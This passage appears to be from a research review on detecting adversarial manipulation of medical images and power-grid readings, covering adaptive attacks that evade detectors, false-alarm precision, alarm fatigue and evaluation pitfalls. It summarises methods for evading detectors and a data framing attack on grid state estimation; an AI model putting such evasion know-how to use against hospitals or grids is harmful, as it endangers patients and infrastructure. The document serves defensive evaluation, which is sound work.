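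A detector in use does not have the original image for comparison, so Yun and colleagues train small networks on normal images to reconstruct the features of the model's earlier layers from those of its last layer. Large errors at only a few layers raise the detection score. A second score measures how much the model's output changes when the image is slightly transformed.

They describe the sudden changes as an empirical hypothesis about what perturbations often do. An attacker may be able to find a perturbation whose effect grows more evenly. Yun and colleagues also study adaptive attacks, but the strong performance they claim in their abstract is for standard attacks.

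Some designers acknowledge that an attacker who knows about their detector can evade it. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) describes a fast detector that needs no training. Its designers say that an attacker who targets the detector's score can bring it close to its normal value, although the attack then succeeds less often or needs a larger perturbation.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, instead trained a detector on adaptive attacks. They leave the original model unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. Throughout training, an attack looks for images that mislead both the model and the current verifier, and the verifier learns to give the correct answer for them. In use, the score is

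$$A(x)=1-p_v(\hat{y}\mid x)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $p_v$ is the probability that the verifier gives to it. If the model answers "cat" and the verifier gives that answer a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9.

The table shows the bypass rate, which is the share of the attacks that fooled the model that also got past the detector. Each attack targeted the detector in its row. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains everyday objects. The verifier's false-alarm rate was 5.1–5.6%.

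| Detector | Limit on the attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 8/255 per pixel | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier | 3.0 in total | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance (simplified) | 8/255 per pixel | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Model's own confidence | 8/255 per pixel | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

The simpler detectors were almost useless against an attacker who targeted them. The verifier caught nearly half of the attacks with a per-pixel limit, including two kinds it was not trained on. But it was trained only on attacks with per-pixel limits, and on two of the three data sets it missed about 95% of attacks with a limit on the total change, which a real attacker can choose to use instead.

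Adaptive training accounted for most of the verifier's success. In a single comparison on CIFAR-10, attacks bypassed the verifier 53.8% of the time with adaptive training and 99.8% of the time without it. The AUC without it was 0.01, because the attack had pushed the perturbed images' scores below those of unaltered images.

The verifier would still miss too many attacks for a hospital or control room that can tolerate few false alarms. At the 1% false-alarm rate that Carlini and Wagner recommend for comparisons, it detected 22% to 29% of the per-pixel attacks.

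Changing a detector's settings after an attack has evaded it is less promising. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) re-tested AmI, a 2018 detector for face recognition that checks whether the model relies on features such as the eyes and nose. With the default setting, it missed three perturbed images. With a different setting, it caught all three but also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the model had classified correctly. The original evaluation of AmI contained only perturbed images, so it could not have revealed this problem.

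### Can noise stop an adaptive attack on medical images?

The noise test that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska designed for medical images caught about 95% of ordinary attacks. They claim that nobody can build an adaptive attack against it, but this is untested. The dropout detector also relied on random choices that the attacker could not predict, but Carlini and Wagner still found perturbations that worked under nearly all of those choices. The methods differ because dropout changes the network at random and the noise test changes the image. Still, the dropout result shows that an attacker does not need to know the random values in advance.

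Randomness made the attack on photographs harder, requiring changes five times as large. Even if noise had a similar effect on medical images, it might not protect them. The ordinary attacks in the 2019 study by Ma, Niu and colleagues needed changes of no more than 1/255 per pixel, and five times that would still be smaller than the changes often needed to attack photographs.

Tramèr's second theorem gives another reason for doubt. It works in the opposite direction from the first, converting a classifier robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ into a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$. The detector flags an image if the classifier gives a different answer for any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it. The noise test is a rough version of this check, but it tries only eight random neighbours, which are unlikely to include the one that would expose a carefully chosen perturbation. The noise experiments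 also used ordinary downstream models, not the robust classifier the theorem requires.

Borderline scans are probably the hardest case. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska note that images the model is uncertain about are easier to attack and more sensitive to noise. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 52%, a drop of a few percentage points reverses the diagnosis. Noise that undid the attack might then change the probability too little to pass the detector's threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these attacks but also flag more unaltered borderline scans.

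Ma, Niu and colleagues also used ordinary attacks when they reported near-perfect AUCs for feature-based detectors. Evading these detectors might require larger changes on medical images, where perturbations stand out more. But the Mahalanobis distance and similar scores failed so completely in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests that a hospital shouldn't assume they would work on scans.

### Evasion within the laws of physics

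An attacker can change the pixels of an image almost freely, but false grid readings have to agree with the grid's equations to pass the residual test. This constraint might make a detector harder to evade.

Hoque and colleagues tested this on the 14-bus network under the linear model, training a random forest on 1,200 normal snapshots and 1,200 with stealthy injections. Unlike the classifiers trained on residuals, which could not detect such injections, the forest could learn which sets of readings were usual. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for normal and attacked snapshots, was 0.97.

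The attacker then searched for injections that the detector would accept, considering only those that corresponded to a possible state of the grid. The macro-F1 fell to 0.33.

In a second version, some lines had no meters, and the attacker had to keep a chosen error in the estimated state. The detector in this version had a macro-F1 of 0.89 against ordinary injections but caught only 26% of the evasive ones. Hoque and colleagues then retrained it with additional physically possible injections, including some that had evaded it. The retrained detector caught 53% of evasive injections, but its macro-F1 against ordinary ones fell to 0.84.

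The physical limits helped little, probably because the attacker still had many possible states to choose from. The limits rule out readings that contradict each other, which the residual test would usually flag anyway.

Hoque and colleagues also attacked a detector that combines network traffic with electrical readings and sorts half-second windows into normal operation and five kinds of attack. Its macro-F1 was 0.96 when attackers did not try to evade it. The table shows how it performed against increasingly capable attackers, before and after retraining on altered data.

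| Attack on the detector | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the readings | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Changes computed on a substitute model | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Changes chosen by querying the detector | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| The same, with traffic features changed too | 0.34 | 0.55 |

The substitute model gave the attacker no advantage over random changes. Hoque and colleagues attribute this to the structure of random forests, which hides the gradients that such attacks rely on. A test limited to this attack would have made the detector look much more robust than it was. However, the attackers in this study could edit the detector's input features directly, which may be impossible on a real grid, so the figures indicate how bad the damage could be rather than predict it.

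Classifying each window several times with added noise and taking a majority vote raised the macro-F1 under the querying attack from 0.67 to 0.80. But it also flagged 9.1% of normal windows.

### Do real attackers face tighter limits?

A real intruder at a utility or hospital may not have the model or the detector, may get only a few attempts, and may control only some of the data. Each of these limits helps some defences much more than others.

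Keeping a detector's parameters secret is weak protection if its general design is known. Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who trained a substitute model on separate but similar data. Against the detector with an extra "attack" class, perturbations made with the substitute worked on the real system 98% of the time. To evade the kernel density detector on the digits, the attacker needed only 5% of the training data, and the defender had used none of that portion. A widely sold medical product might be even easier to study, because an attacker could examine one installation and then target another.

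Secrets about a particular grid are more valuable. An attacker who doesn't know a line's reactance would not learn it from a substitute model trained on another grid. The earlier simulations showed that partly wrong information can even make an attacker easier to detect. A moving-target defence, which keeps changing such facts, benefits most from this limit on what an attacker knows. But secrecy about the network did not stop the attacks that learned from past measurements.

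The attack on the 14-bus detector used the probability the detector gave to each candidate, so a limit on queries would hinder attacks like it. A control room has no reason to send that probability back to the source of a reading. Without it, the attacker has to learn from failures, and each failure may raise an alarm. However, an intruder who has copied the detector can make any number of attempts offline.

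Limiting the attacker's access to the data probably helps most. Secure meters limit stealthy injections, and trusted sunlight data limit false solar readings. The operating-state test should benefit too, because an attacker needs access to readings from many buses to hide from it. A detector that examines only a single scan has no comparable protection, because anyone who can rewrite the scan controls all of the detector's input.

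The argument that real attackers are limited does not fit well with the tests that produce the highest detection rates. White-box tests on medical models usually assume an attacker who has the model but knows nothing about the detector next to it. Such an attacker could often find out about the detector too, and would need little more skill to take its score into account. An intruder who knows less is more likely to replay old data, enter a false value or paste in a tumour, and a detector of adversarial perturbations may fail to detect any of these.

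## How many alarms would be false, and do published detection rates hold in service?

Researchers usually test detectors on data in which a large share of the inputs, often half, are attacks. In a working hospital or control room, nearly every input is genuine, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Out of $N$ inputs, the detector correctly flags $N\pi d$ and wrongly flags $N(1-\pi)f$. Precision is therefore

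$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

The noise test for medical images by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska had an average detection rate of 94.8% and an average false-alarm rate of 3.0%. The table shows how its precision would depend on the frequency of attacks.

| Manipulated images | Precision | False alarms for each true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 0.03 |
| 1 in 100 | 24% | 3 |
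| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1% | 32 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.32% | 316 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 3,165 |

Suppose a hospital processes 1,000 images a day and an attacker alters one in every 100,000. Staff would see about 30 false alarms a day and a true alarm about once every 105 days, so roughly one alarm in 3,200 would be true. The attack rate is a guess, because there are no confirmed attacks from which to estimate it.

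A higher detection rate would hardly help. Even if the test caught every manipulated image, only one alarm in 3,000 would be true. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 images.

If the scores of unaltered images follow a normal distribution centred on zero, about 2.3% of them exceed the noise test's usual threshold of two standard deviations and trigger false alarms. A false-alarm rate of one in 105,000 would need a threshold of about 4.3 standard deviations. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska don't report how many attacks the test would still catch at that threshold. Real scores also often have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts.

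### How many alarms can people handle?

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector makes a decision. The table compares the noise test with two others. The 2.4% rate comes from the classifier that Hoque and colleagues tested on real grid traffic, and the 1% for glucose is an assumed rate that would look good in most research papers.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Decisions | False alarms | Average time between them |
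|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 3.0% | 1,000 a day | 30 a day | 48 minutes |
| Grid traffic | 2.4% | One every two minutes | 6 per eight-hour shift | 83 minutes |
| Glucose readings | 1% | One every five minutes | 3 per patient per day | 8 hours 20 minutes |

In the grid recordings, attacks took up 9% of the two-minute windows, and about two alarms in three were true. If attacks took up one window in 10,000, only about one alarm in 530 would be true at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

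Three false alarms a day may be tolerable for one patient, but a clinic monitoring 200 patients would get nearly 600. Patients with unusual readings also tend to set off more false alarms than others.

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly to later ones, or to ignore them. Hospitals already have this problem, known as alarm fatigue, with bedside monitors. A tampering detector would add to the problem, and few of its alarms would matter. A patient who has found hundreds of flagged glucose readings to be genuine may start to approve them without checking. None of the detector experiments described so far tested how working staff or patients respond to the alarms, so the size of the effect is unknown.

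Control rooms have two main formal references on alarm management. One is the International Society of Automation's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2. Intertek Inform, a standards seller, lists the 2016 edition as the latest, but the American National Standards Institute's web shop marks it as historical. The other is EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that own or operate industrial sites. Its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm systems* (2024), replaced one from 2013.

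A rule of thumb long associated with both documents is that one operator can comfortably handle an average of about one alarm every ten minutes. The traffic classifier's six false alarms per shift are an eighth of that rate, but the operator also has to handle every other alarm the control system presents. ISA-18.2 covers all of these, including alarms from fire and gas systems. A utility that ran a similar classifier at each of 50 substations would get about 36 false alarms an hour, six times the rate in the rule of thumb.

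Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, notes in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that operators also need time to carry out a defined response before the situation gets worse. An operator can do little with an alarm that only flags unusual network traffic. Hoque and colleagues expect a working system to need a false-alarm rate much lower than six a shift.

### Setting a threshold from costs

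Low precision does not by itself make a detector useless, because missing an attack can cost far more than checking a false alarm. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a missed attack. Flagging an input with score $s$ is worthwhile if the expected cost of ignoring it is greater than the expected cost of checking it:

$$P(\text{attack}\mid s)\,C_M>P(\text{no attack}\mid s)\,C_F$$

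Bayes' theorem turns this into a rule about the score itself:

$$\frac{p(s\mid\text{attack})}{p(s\mid\text{no attack})}>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how common the score is among manipulated inputs divided by how common it is among unaltered ones. As an invented example, suppose that checking a false alarm costs \$30 of staff time, a missed attack costs \$300,000 and one image in 100,000 is manipulated. The right side is then 10, so the detector should flag an image only if its score is at least ten times as common among manipulated images as among unaltered ones. If attacks were ten times rarer, the required ratio would be 100.

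Using the same figures and the noise test's published rates, checking its 30 false alarms a day would cost roughly \$900. The test would catch an average of 0.0095 attacks a day, saving about \$2,800 at \$300,000 per attack. The hospital would save more than it spent even though 3,165 of every 3,166 alarms were false. The test would break even if a missed attack cost about \$95,000.

This calculation assumes that staff recognise every true alarm as an attack. If they recognised only one in five, the break-even cost would rise to about \$475,000. Recognition could realistically fall that low after three months of false alarms. In the *CT-GAN* study, radiologists mistook most false tumours for real ones even when they knew some scans were fake.

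The frequency of attacks is also too uncertain for a precise optimum to be much use. It may be more practical to start from the number of alarms that staff can check properly. If they have time to check one false alarm a day, the hospital needs a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and can set the threshold at the score that only one unaltered image in 1,000 exceeds. Estimating that threshold takes a lot of data. A set of 100,000 unaltered images would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The chest X-ray test set used by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska had 624 images, and at a rate of 0.1% would probably produce at most one false alarm.

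Having fixed the threshold this way, the hospital can measure how many attacks the detector catches and decide whether it is still worth running.

### Why repeated evidence helps

One suspicious score rarely outweighs the rarity of attacks, but several together can. If the scores are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid s_1,\dots,s_n)}{P(\text{no attack}\mid s_1,\dots,s_n)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(s_i\mid\text{attack})}{p(s_i\mid\text{no attack})}$$

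With a detection rate of 94.8% and a false-alarm rate of 3.0%, an alarm is 31.6 times as likely under attack as without one. If the chance of an attack is one in 100,000, the odds after one alarm are about 3,200 to 1 against an attack. A second independent alarm lowers them to 100 to 1, and a third to about 3 to 1. After a fourth, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of an attack.

Independent evidence can be hard to get. The noise test checks each image with eight random noise patterns, but if the image is unusual, all eight results may be misleading in the same way. Detectors that use different data would probably give more independent evidence, for example if one checks a scan and another checks the network it arrived over.

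The rate of false alerts from a glucose app depends heavily on whether false flags are independent. Suppose the app alerts the patient only after three flagged readings in a row. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a false alert would occur about once in nine years. But a loose sensor or an unusual meal can affect several readings. If 1% of readings were still falsely flagged, but half of those flags were followed by another, the alert condition would be met at about 0.25% of readings, or 0.7 times a day.

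Waiting for three readings also delays the alert by ten minutes, and an attacker who alters only one or two readings at a time would never trigger it. A cumulative test such as CUSUM is more flexible, because one very large deviation or many small ones can trigger it.

### Time between false alarms and undetected damage

A detection rate is little help in choosing between detectors if the attacker adapts to the threshold. Any attack that stays below the threshold has a detection rate of 0%, whichever detector is in use, but some detectors force the attacker to make much smaller changes. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed a measure of this in 2016. It compares two quantities at each threshold:

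1. The average time between false alarms, which is the length of a period without attacks divided by the number of alarms in it.
2. The greatest damage per unit of time that an undetected attacker can do, such as how fast they can raise the water level in a tank. The attacker knows the detector, its model of the plant and its threshold.

A higher threshold lengthens the time between false alarms but lets an attacker do more damage without being detected. One detector is better than another if it allows less damage for the same time between false alarms.

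Urbina and colleagues prefer to measure the time between false alarms rather than the false-alarm rate, because a rate of 0.1% means little unless one knows how often the detector makes a decision. Some cumulative tests also wait for more evidence before deciding, so the number of decisions they make isn't fixed.

In the slow-ramp experiments described earlier, Hoque and colleagues counted the share of normal runs on the 118-bus network that had a false alarm, and each run lasted 40 steps. The forecast test's 6.7% means six alarms in 90 runs, or roughly one every 600 steps. The operating-state test raised one alarm in 3,600 steps. If the state estimator ran once a minute, the forecast test would raise a false alarm every 10 hours and the operating-state test every 60 hours, although a single alarm is very weak evidence for the second figure.

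A grid operator could compare these times with the false power flow that an attacker can maintain unnoticed. On the 14-bus network, the operating-state score stood out at a shift of 0.36 degrees, which corresponds to a false flow of about 6 megawatts on a line with a reactance of 0.1.

Urbina and colleagues tried their measure on a small water-treatment plant, where they could attack real equipment. In their first trials, they set two tests to a false-alarm probability of 1%. One used only the difference between the current reading and its predicted value, while the other, a cumulative test, added up errors over time. Both caught false acidity readings, but only the cumulative test caught an attack on the pump that added the acid. It also caught several random attacks, so an ordinary evaluation would have given it a detection rate of 100%.

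They then designed attacks to stay below the thresholds. Under a memoryless test, an attacker can put every false reading a full threshold away from the prediction. Under a cumulative test, the attacker can bring the running total up to the threshold only once, and after that each reading can differ from the prediction by no more than the test's allowance. In the earlier CUSUM example, the allowance was 0.5, or half of a typical forecast error. A memoryless test with a threshold of 3 would permit a deviation six times as large on every reading.

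In one experiment at the plant, the attacker falsified level readings to make a tank overflow. The test without a memory could prevent the overflow only at very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented it with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms, or about three per eight-hour shift, but this estimate comes from only eight hours of normal operation.

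When the attacker falsified acidity readings, the best prediction model delayed damage to the filters for more than five minutes, while two others delayed it for less than three. None of the three could prevent the damage indefinitely, so the detector's value depended on whether somebody could respond within a few minutes.

Most of the earlier studies that Urbina and colleagues reviewed used tests that judged each reading separately. A single medical scan usually provides no sequence of readings to accumulate. The same measure could still apply if "damage" meant, for example, the largest change in predicted cancer risk that an attacker could cause without being detected.

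### How scores change on later data

All of these calculations start from a measured false-alarm or detection rate, and the way researchers divide their data can make that rate look too good. Hoque and colleagues tested this with their six-class detector for half-second windows of network traffic and electrical readings. They scored it by macro-F1, which for a set of classes $C$ is

$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}$$

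Here $P_c$ and $R_c$ are the precision and detection rate for class $c$. Every class counts equally, however rare. If five classes score 1.0 and one scores 0.4, macro-F1 is 0.9, so the average can be high even when the detector misses most attacks of one kind.

They divided the same 1,529 windows in four ways.

| Training and test data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Five random parts, with each part as the test set in turn | 0.96 |
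| Five unbroken blocks of time, with each block as the test set in turn | 0.93 |
| Earlier windows for training and the next 15% for testing, from eight starting points | 0.88 on average |
| The first 75% for training and the last 25% for testing | 0.80 |

Neighbouring windows are often nearly identical, so a random split puts close copies of many test windows in the training data. This is a form of leakage, where training data contains information about the test data. Splitting the data into unbroken blocks largely prevents this, and it lowered the score by only 0.03.

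Hoque and colleagues attribute most of the remaining drop to changes in the data over time. In the eight tests on later data, scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 and generally fell as the starting point moved later. The final figure of 0.80 comes from a single split of the data with 381 test windows, so the average of 0.88 is probably the better estimate.

Even the 0.88 figure is weak evidence of how well the detector would work after a year. Each kind of attack had its own recording, which lasted only minutes, so the "later" data were only slightly later than the earlier data. All 1,529 windows together cover less than 13 minutes. Some of the fall may also be because an intruder does different things at the beginning and end of an attack.

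A random division can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. The table shows the five types that Hoque and colleagues compared.

| Model | Random division | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network using five successive windows | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Neural network using one window | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.79 |

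The network that used five successive windows scored highest under the random division, but its score fell the most on later data, probably because it had benefited most from the similarity between neighbouring windows. On later data, the top four models' scores differed by only 0.03, which is less than the random division had inflated any of them.

The false-alarm rate can also exceed its target. In simulations on the 14-bus network, Hoque and colleagues set thresholds to give a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the actual rate averaged about 6% over 20 repetitions and reached 8% in one of them. They attribute the 8% to the limited amount of normal data used to set the threshold. The shortened-input check for demand forecasts was meant to have a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but its actual rates were as high as 7.2%.

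### Attacks recorded in separate sessions

Each kind of attack had its own recording, so a detector could score well by learning to recognise the recordings. If the network was busier during the ransomware recording, a model could label every busy window as ransomware. The number of packets and their total length influenced the random forest most, and both could reflect either the attack or that day's ordinary traffic.

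Testing on later data doesn't remove this problem, because the later windows of each attack come from the same recording as the earlier ones. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound. A better test would include normal operation and several kinds of attack in the same session, and evaluate the detector on a session it had not seen.

The false data injections in this data set were also unusually easy to find. The random forest correctly classified all of the test windows that contained them, about 63 in total. The injections made the measured current vary by about 11 times its normal standard deviation, which a stealthy injection would not do.

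Medical data can have the same weakness. If the unaltered scans come from one hospital and the altered ones from another, a detector can learn to tell the hospitals apart. Using altered and unaltered versions of the same scans avoids this, provided that both versions of each scan are in the same set, either training or test.

### Accuracy without detection

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, tested three classifiers on data from a research water-treatment plant in Singapore. The test data contained one record per second, with 396,019 during normal operation and 53,900 during 36 attacks.

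One classifier, a random forest, labelled every record as normal, so it detected nothing. Its accuracy was still 88% because 88% of the records were normal. Its recall was 1.0 and its F1 score was 0.94 because Mustafa and colleagues calculated both for the normal class. They warn that accuracy can mislead, and they publish the full counts, which make the failure easy to see.

The best classifier raised no false alarms and flagged 34,060 of the attack records, a detection rate of 63%. Its published accuracy was 95%. A third classifier, a decision tree, flagged 46 attack records in its worst result and 31,973 in its best, so a single run would have been a poor measure of its performance.

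Mustafa and colleagues also made 112,480 training examples by perturbing records from the attack data set used for testing, although they describe that data as unseen during training. The classifiers therefore learned from altered copies of the attacks they were tested on, and a new kind of attack could be harder for them to detect.

### Scoring rules that flatter a detector

An attack on a plant or a patient lasts for some time, so researchers have to decide whether to count detected attacks or detected records. One common rule counts every record in an attack as detected if the detector flagged at least one of them. This rule can produce meaningless scores, although the idea behind it is reasonable, because a single alarm may be enough to alert an operator.

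A detector that ignores its input and flags 1% of records at random can score well under this rule. If the 36 attacks in data like the water plant's were equally long, each would last about 1,500 records. The detector would almost certainly flag at least one record in every attack, so all 53,900 attack records would count as detected. It would also flag about 3,960 normal records, giving it a precision of 93% and an F1 score of 0.96. Scored record by record, the same detector would have an F1 score of 0.02.

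Mustafa and colleagues scored each record separately, so their results do not have this problem. But their 63% could mean either that the classifier caught every attack partway through or that it caught some attacks completely and missed others, and an operator would want to know which.

A fairer method is to measure how many attacks the detector caught, how long it took to detect each one and how often it raised false alarms. The random detector would still catch all 36 attacks, but it would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds.

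### Cases left out of the score

The noise test's detection rate on chest X-rays fell to 86.1% when the score included failed attacks and images the model had already misdiagnosed.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also narrowed the same test to the 429 of 624 images for which the original prediction was within 0.2 of the correct answer. The detection rate rose to 98.0%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. A hospital could not select its images this way, because it doesn't know the correct diagnosis in advance. It could instead ignore diagnoses the model was uncertain about, but some confident diagnoses are wrong.

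They also tried five strengths of noise on the test images before choosing one. The published rates are therefore partly the result of choosing the setting that worked best on those images, and a different setting might work better on new ones.

A detector's score also rises when it can leave uncertain cases undecided. When Hoque and colleagues set aside the 20% of windows about which their random forest was least confident, its macro-F1 on the rest rose from 0.956 to 0.993. Someone would still have to examine the windows set aside. If the detector processed two windows a second, there would be more than 11,000 of them in an eight-hour shift.

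### New hospitals and new seasons

A threshold that works in one hospital may not work in another. Suppose a detector's scores for unaltered images follow a normal distribution, and the threshold is two standard deviations above the average. In a hospital with 1,000 unaltered images a day, the detector would raise about 23 false alarms a day. If a different scanner raised every score by half a standard deviation, there would be about 67, and a rise of one standard deviation would produce about 159.

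A hospital that checked only the AUC would not notice if the scores of manipulated and unaltered images rose by the same amount, because the detector would rank the images as before and the AUC would not change.

A fall in the scores could be more dangerous, because the detector would miss more attacks and nobody would see the ones it missed. If the scores dropped by half a standard deviation, false alarms would fall to about six a day, and staff would probably welcome the change.

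On a power grid, normal data change with the weather, the season and the equipment in use. A detector trained on spring data may have had no examples of air-conditioning demand in a heatwave. The simulations of the operating-state test used synthetic loads, and Hoque and colleagues expect that real daily and seasonal changes would make normal data vary in some additional directions. They think the test would still work, because conditions at different buses are strongly correlated, but they have not confirmed this with measured loads.

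Operators can limit the problem by updating the threshold with recent data. If the updates are automatic, however, data from a slow attack could become part of the detector's baseline. It would be safer to use data that someone has checked against another source, and to investigate sudden falls in alarms as well as rises. ISA's *Alarm System Monitoring, Assessment, and Auditing* (2022) supplements ISA-18.2 with guidance on checking industrial alarm systems in general once they are in use.

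### What a credible trial would report

Researchers can't normally attack a working grid or hospital, so they have to measure false alarms and detection in different settings. Urbina and colleagues consider data from working systems best for measuring false alarms, and simulations best for measuring the damage an attacker could do. A physical test plant is moderately useful for both. None of the earlier studies they reviewed had used all three.

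A hospital or utility could first run the detector on live data for several months without showing its alarms to staff, to measure the false-alarm rate without disturbing anyone's work. Researchers could then add attacks to a separate copy of the same data and run the detector at the same threshold. Finally, staff in a simulated control room or reading room could work with a mix of the detector's actual false alarms and planted true ones. This would test whether they still recognise an attack after many false alarms.

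The table lists the figures that such a trial should publish.

| Figure | Reason for reporting it |
|---|---|
| False alarms per shift, per patient-day or per 1,000 images | Staff can compare it with the time they have |
| False alarms for each site, season and patient group | An average can hide a ward or group with far too many |
| Detection rate for each kind of attack at the same threshold | A detector may catch one kind and miss another |
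| Detection rate against an attacker who knows about the detector | Ordinary attacks can greatly overstate protection |
| Time from the start of an attack to the alarm | A late alarm may not prevent harm |
| Greatest damage that an undetected attacker can do | Some attacks will always stay below the threshold |
| Number of excluded inputs and failed attacks, with reasons | Exclusions can raise the detection rate |
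| Time between collecting the training data and the test data | A few minutes say little about next year |
| Precision at several assumed attack frequencies | Nobody knows the true frequency |
| Share of true alarms that staff recognise | An alarm that staff dismiss protects nobody |

Each rate also needs a confidence interval. A detector that catches all of 50 simulated attacks could still have a true detection rate as low as 94%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, three months without a false alarm shows only that false alarms occur less than about once a month on average. To show that an image detector wrongly flags fewer than one unaltered scan in 100,000, a trial would need about 300,000 unaltered scans without a false alarm. At 1,000 scans a day, that would take about 300 days.

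## What should happen to an input once it is flagged?

Once a detector flags an input, either the downstream model needs a replacement input or someone has to act without the model. Most of the experiments described so far don't test this step. Most alarms in real use would probably be false, so the response also has to do little harm when the input is genuine.

### Six possible responses

A relay, which disconnects a faulty power line, may send a command that must arrive within 3 milliseconds. A state estimator can usually wait several seconds, and a glucose app has about five minutes before the next reading. A day-ahead demand forecast can often wait an hour. A radiologist may have a day to read a routine scan but only minutes if the patient may be having a stroke.

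| Response | How long the decision must be able to wait | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the input | Under a millisecond | A genuine command or warning never arrives |
| Measure again | Seconds for a grid meter, minutes for a glucose sensor or scanner | Delay and, for a CT scan, more radiation |
| Replace it with an estimate | Under a second | The model misses a genuine sudden change |
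| Repair it | Milliseconds | The repair removes a rare but real event |
| Use a simpler fallback | Almost no time, if the fallback is ready | Forecasts or doses are less accurate for as long as it lasts |
| Send it to a person | Minutes to hours | Staff lose time and treatment may start late |

These responses work best together. A control centre might use an estimate immediately and have a technician check the meter the same day. The estimate should be labelled so that anyone who uses it later can see it is not a measurement. For the same reason, the original readings should stay in storage after wavelet repair.

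Measuring again helps only if the attacker cannot also alter the new measurement. A second reading from the same meter over the same link may contain the same false value.

### A suspect reading at a substation

In the three-bus triangle used earlier, the true flows are 0.1 on line 1–2, 0.2 on line 1–3 and 0.1 on line 2–3, and someone has changed the reading for line 1–3 to 0.5. The residual test raises an alarm but can't show which reading is wrong. The usual procedure is to remove one reading and estimate the state again.

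| Reading removed | Estimated flow, 1–2 | Estimated flow, 1–3 | Estimated flow, 2–3 | New residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1–2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Line 1–3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Line 2–3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Removing the reading on line 1–3 gives the right answer. Removing either of the other two readings keeps the false one, but the alarm still stops because two readings always fit two unknown angles exactly.

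A grid is observable if its measurements determine every angle. A critical set is a group of meters whose removal would make the grid unobservable, although removing only some of them would not. In the triangle, any two meters form a critical set. Once one meter is removed, each remaining meter is critical on its own, and its residual is zero whatever it reads.

*Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2013) describes how an attacker could exploit the removal procedure by injecting false readings designed to trigger the test and make good meters look faulty. The program then removes the good readings, and the false ones that remain agree with each other. Under certain conditions, this attack needs only about half the meters in a critical set, whereas a stealthy injection needs the whole set. The attacker must know the line parameters but does not need to see the current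 readings. The attack also worked in simulations with the nonlinear model.

An operator could handle a suspect reading like this:

1. Check whether the grid would still be observable without it, and whether any remaining meter would become critical.
2. If there are enough spare measurements, remove the reading and estimate again, but also try removing the other suspects. If several choices fit equally well, treat that part of the grid as uncertain.
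3. Look for independent evidence, such as a phasor measurement unit or staff at the substation.
4. If removal would make part of the grid unobservable, substitute a forecast and give it a low weight in the estimate.
5. Keep extra generation in reserve until someone has checked the meter.

Suppose the meter on line 2–3 is already out of service and a forecast test flags the 0.5 on line 1–3. The reading of 0.1 on line 1–2 determines only the angle at bus 2. If the forecast demand at bus 3 is 0.3, the estimator can add the equation

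$$\theta_2-2\theta_3=0.3$$

because bus 3 receives its power over lines 1–3 and 2–3. With $\theta_2=-0.1$, this gives $\theta_3=-0.2$ and a flow of 0.2 on line 1–3, which is correct. If the forecast typically errs by 0.05, the flow typically errs by about 0.025, compared with 0.01 for a meter.

But if the alarm was false and 0.5 was the real flow, the substitute value has hidden a possible overload. The operator should therefore plan for both values until someone has checked the meter.

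### A patient who cannot wait

Suppose a patient has signs of a stroke and a detector flags the head scan. Doctors need the scan to tell a blocked artery from a bleed, because a drug that dissolves clots can make a bleed much worse. Treatment works better the sooner it starts, so blocking the scan could itself harm the patient. A hospital could instead take these steps:

1. Show the scan to the radiologist immediately, with a warning, and withhold the model's result.
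2. Have the scanner's operator compare it with the image on the scanner's own screen. A difference would mean that the image changed on the network or in the archive.
3. If doubt remains and the patient's condition allows, repeat the scan and read it at the scanner.
4. Let the treating doctor decide from the images, the symptoms and an examination, without waiting for the investigation to finish.

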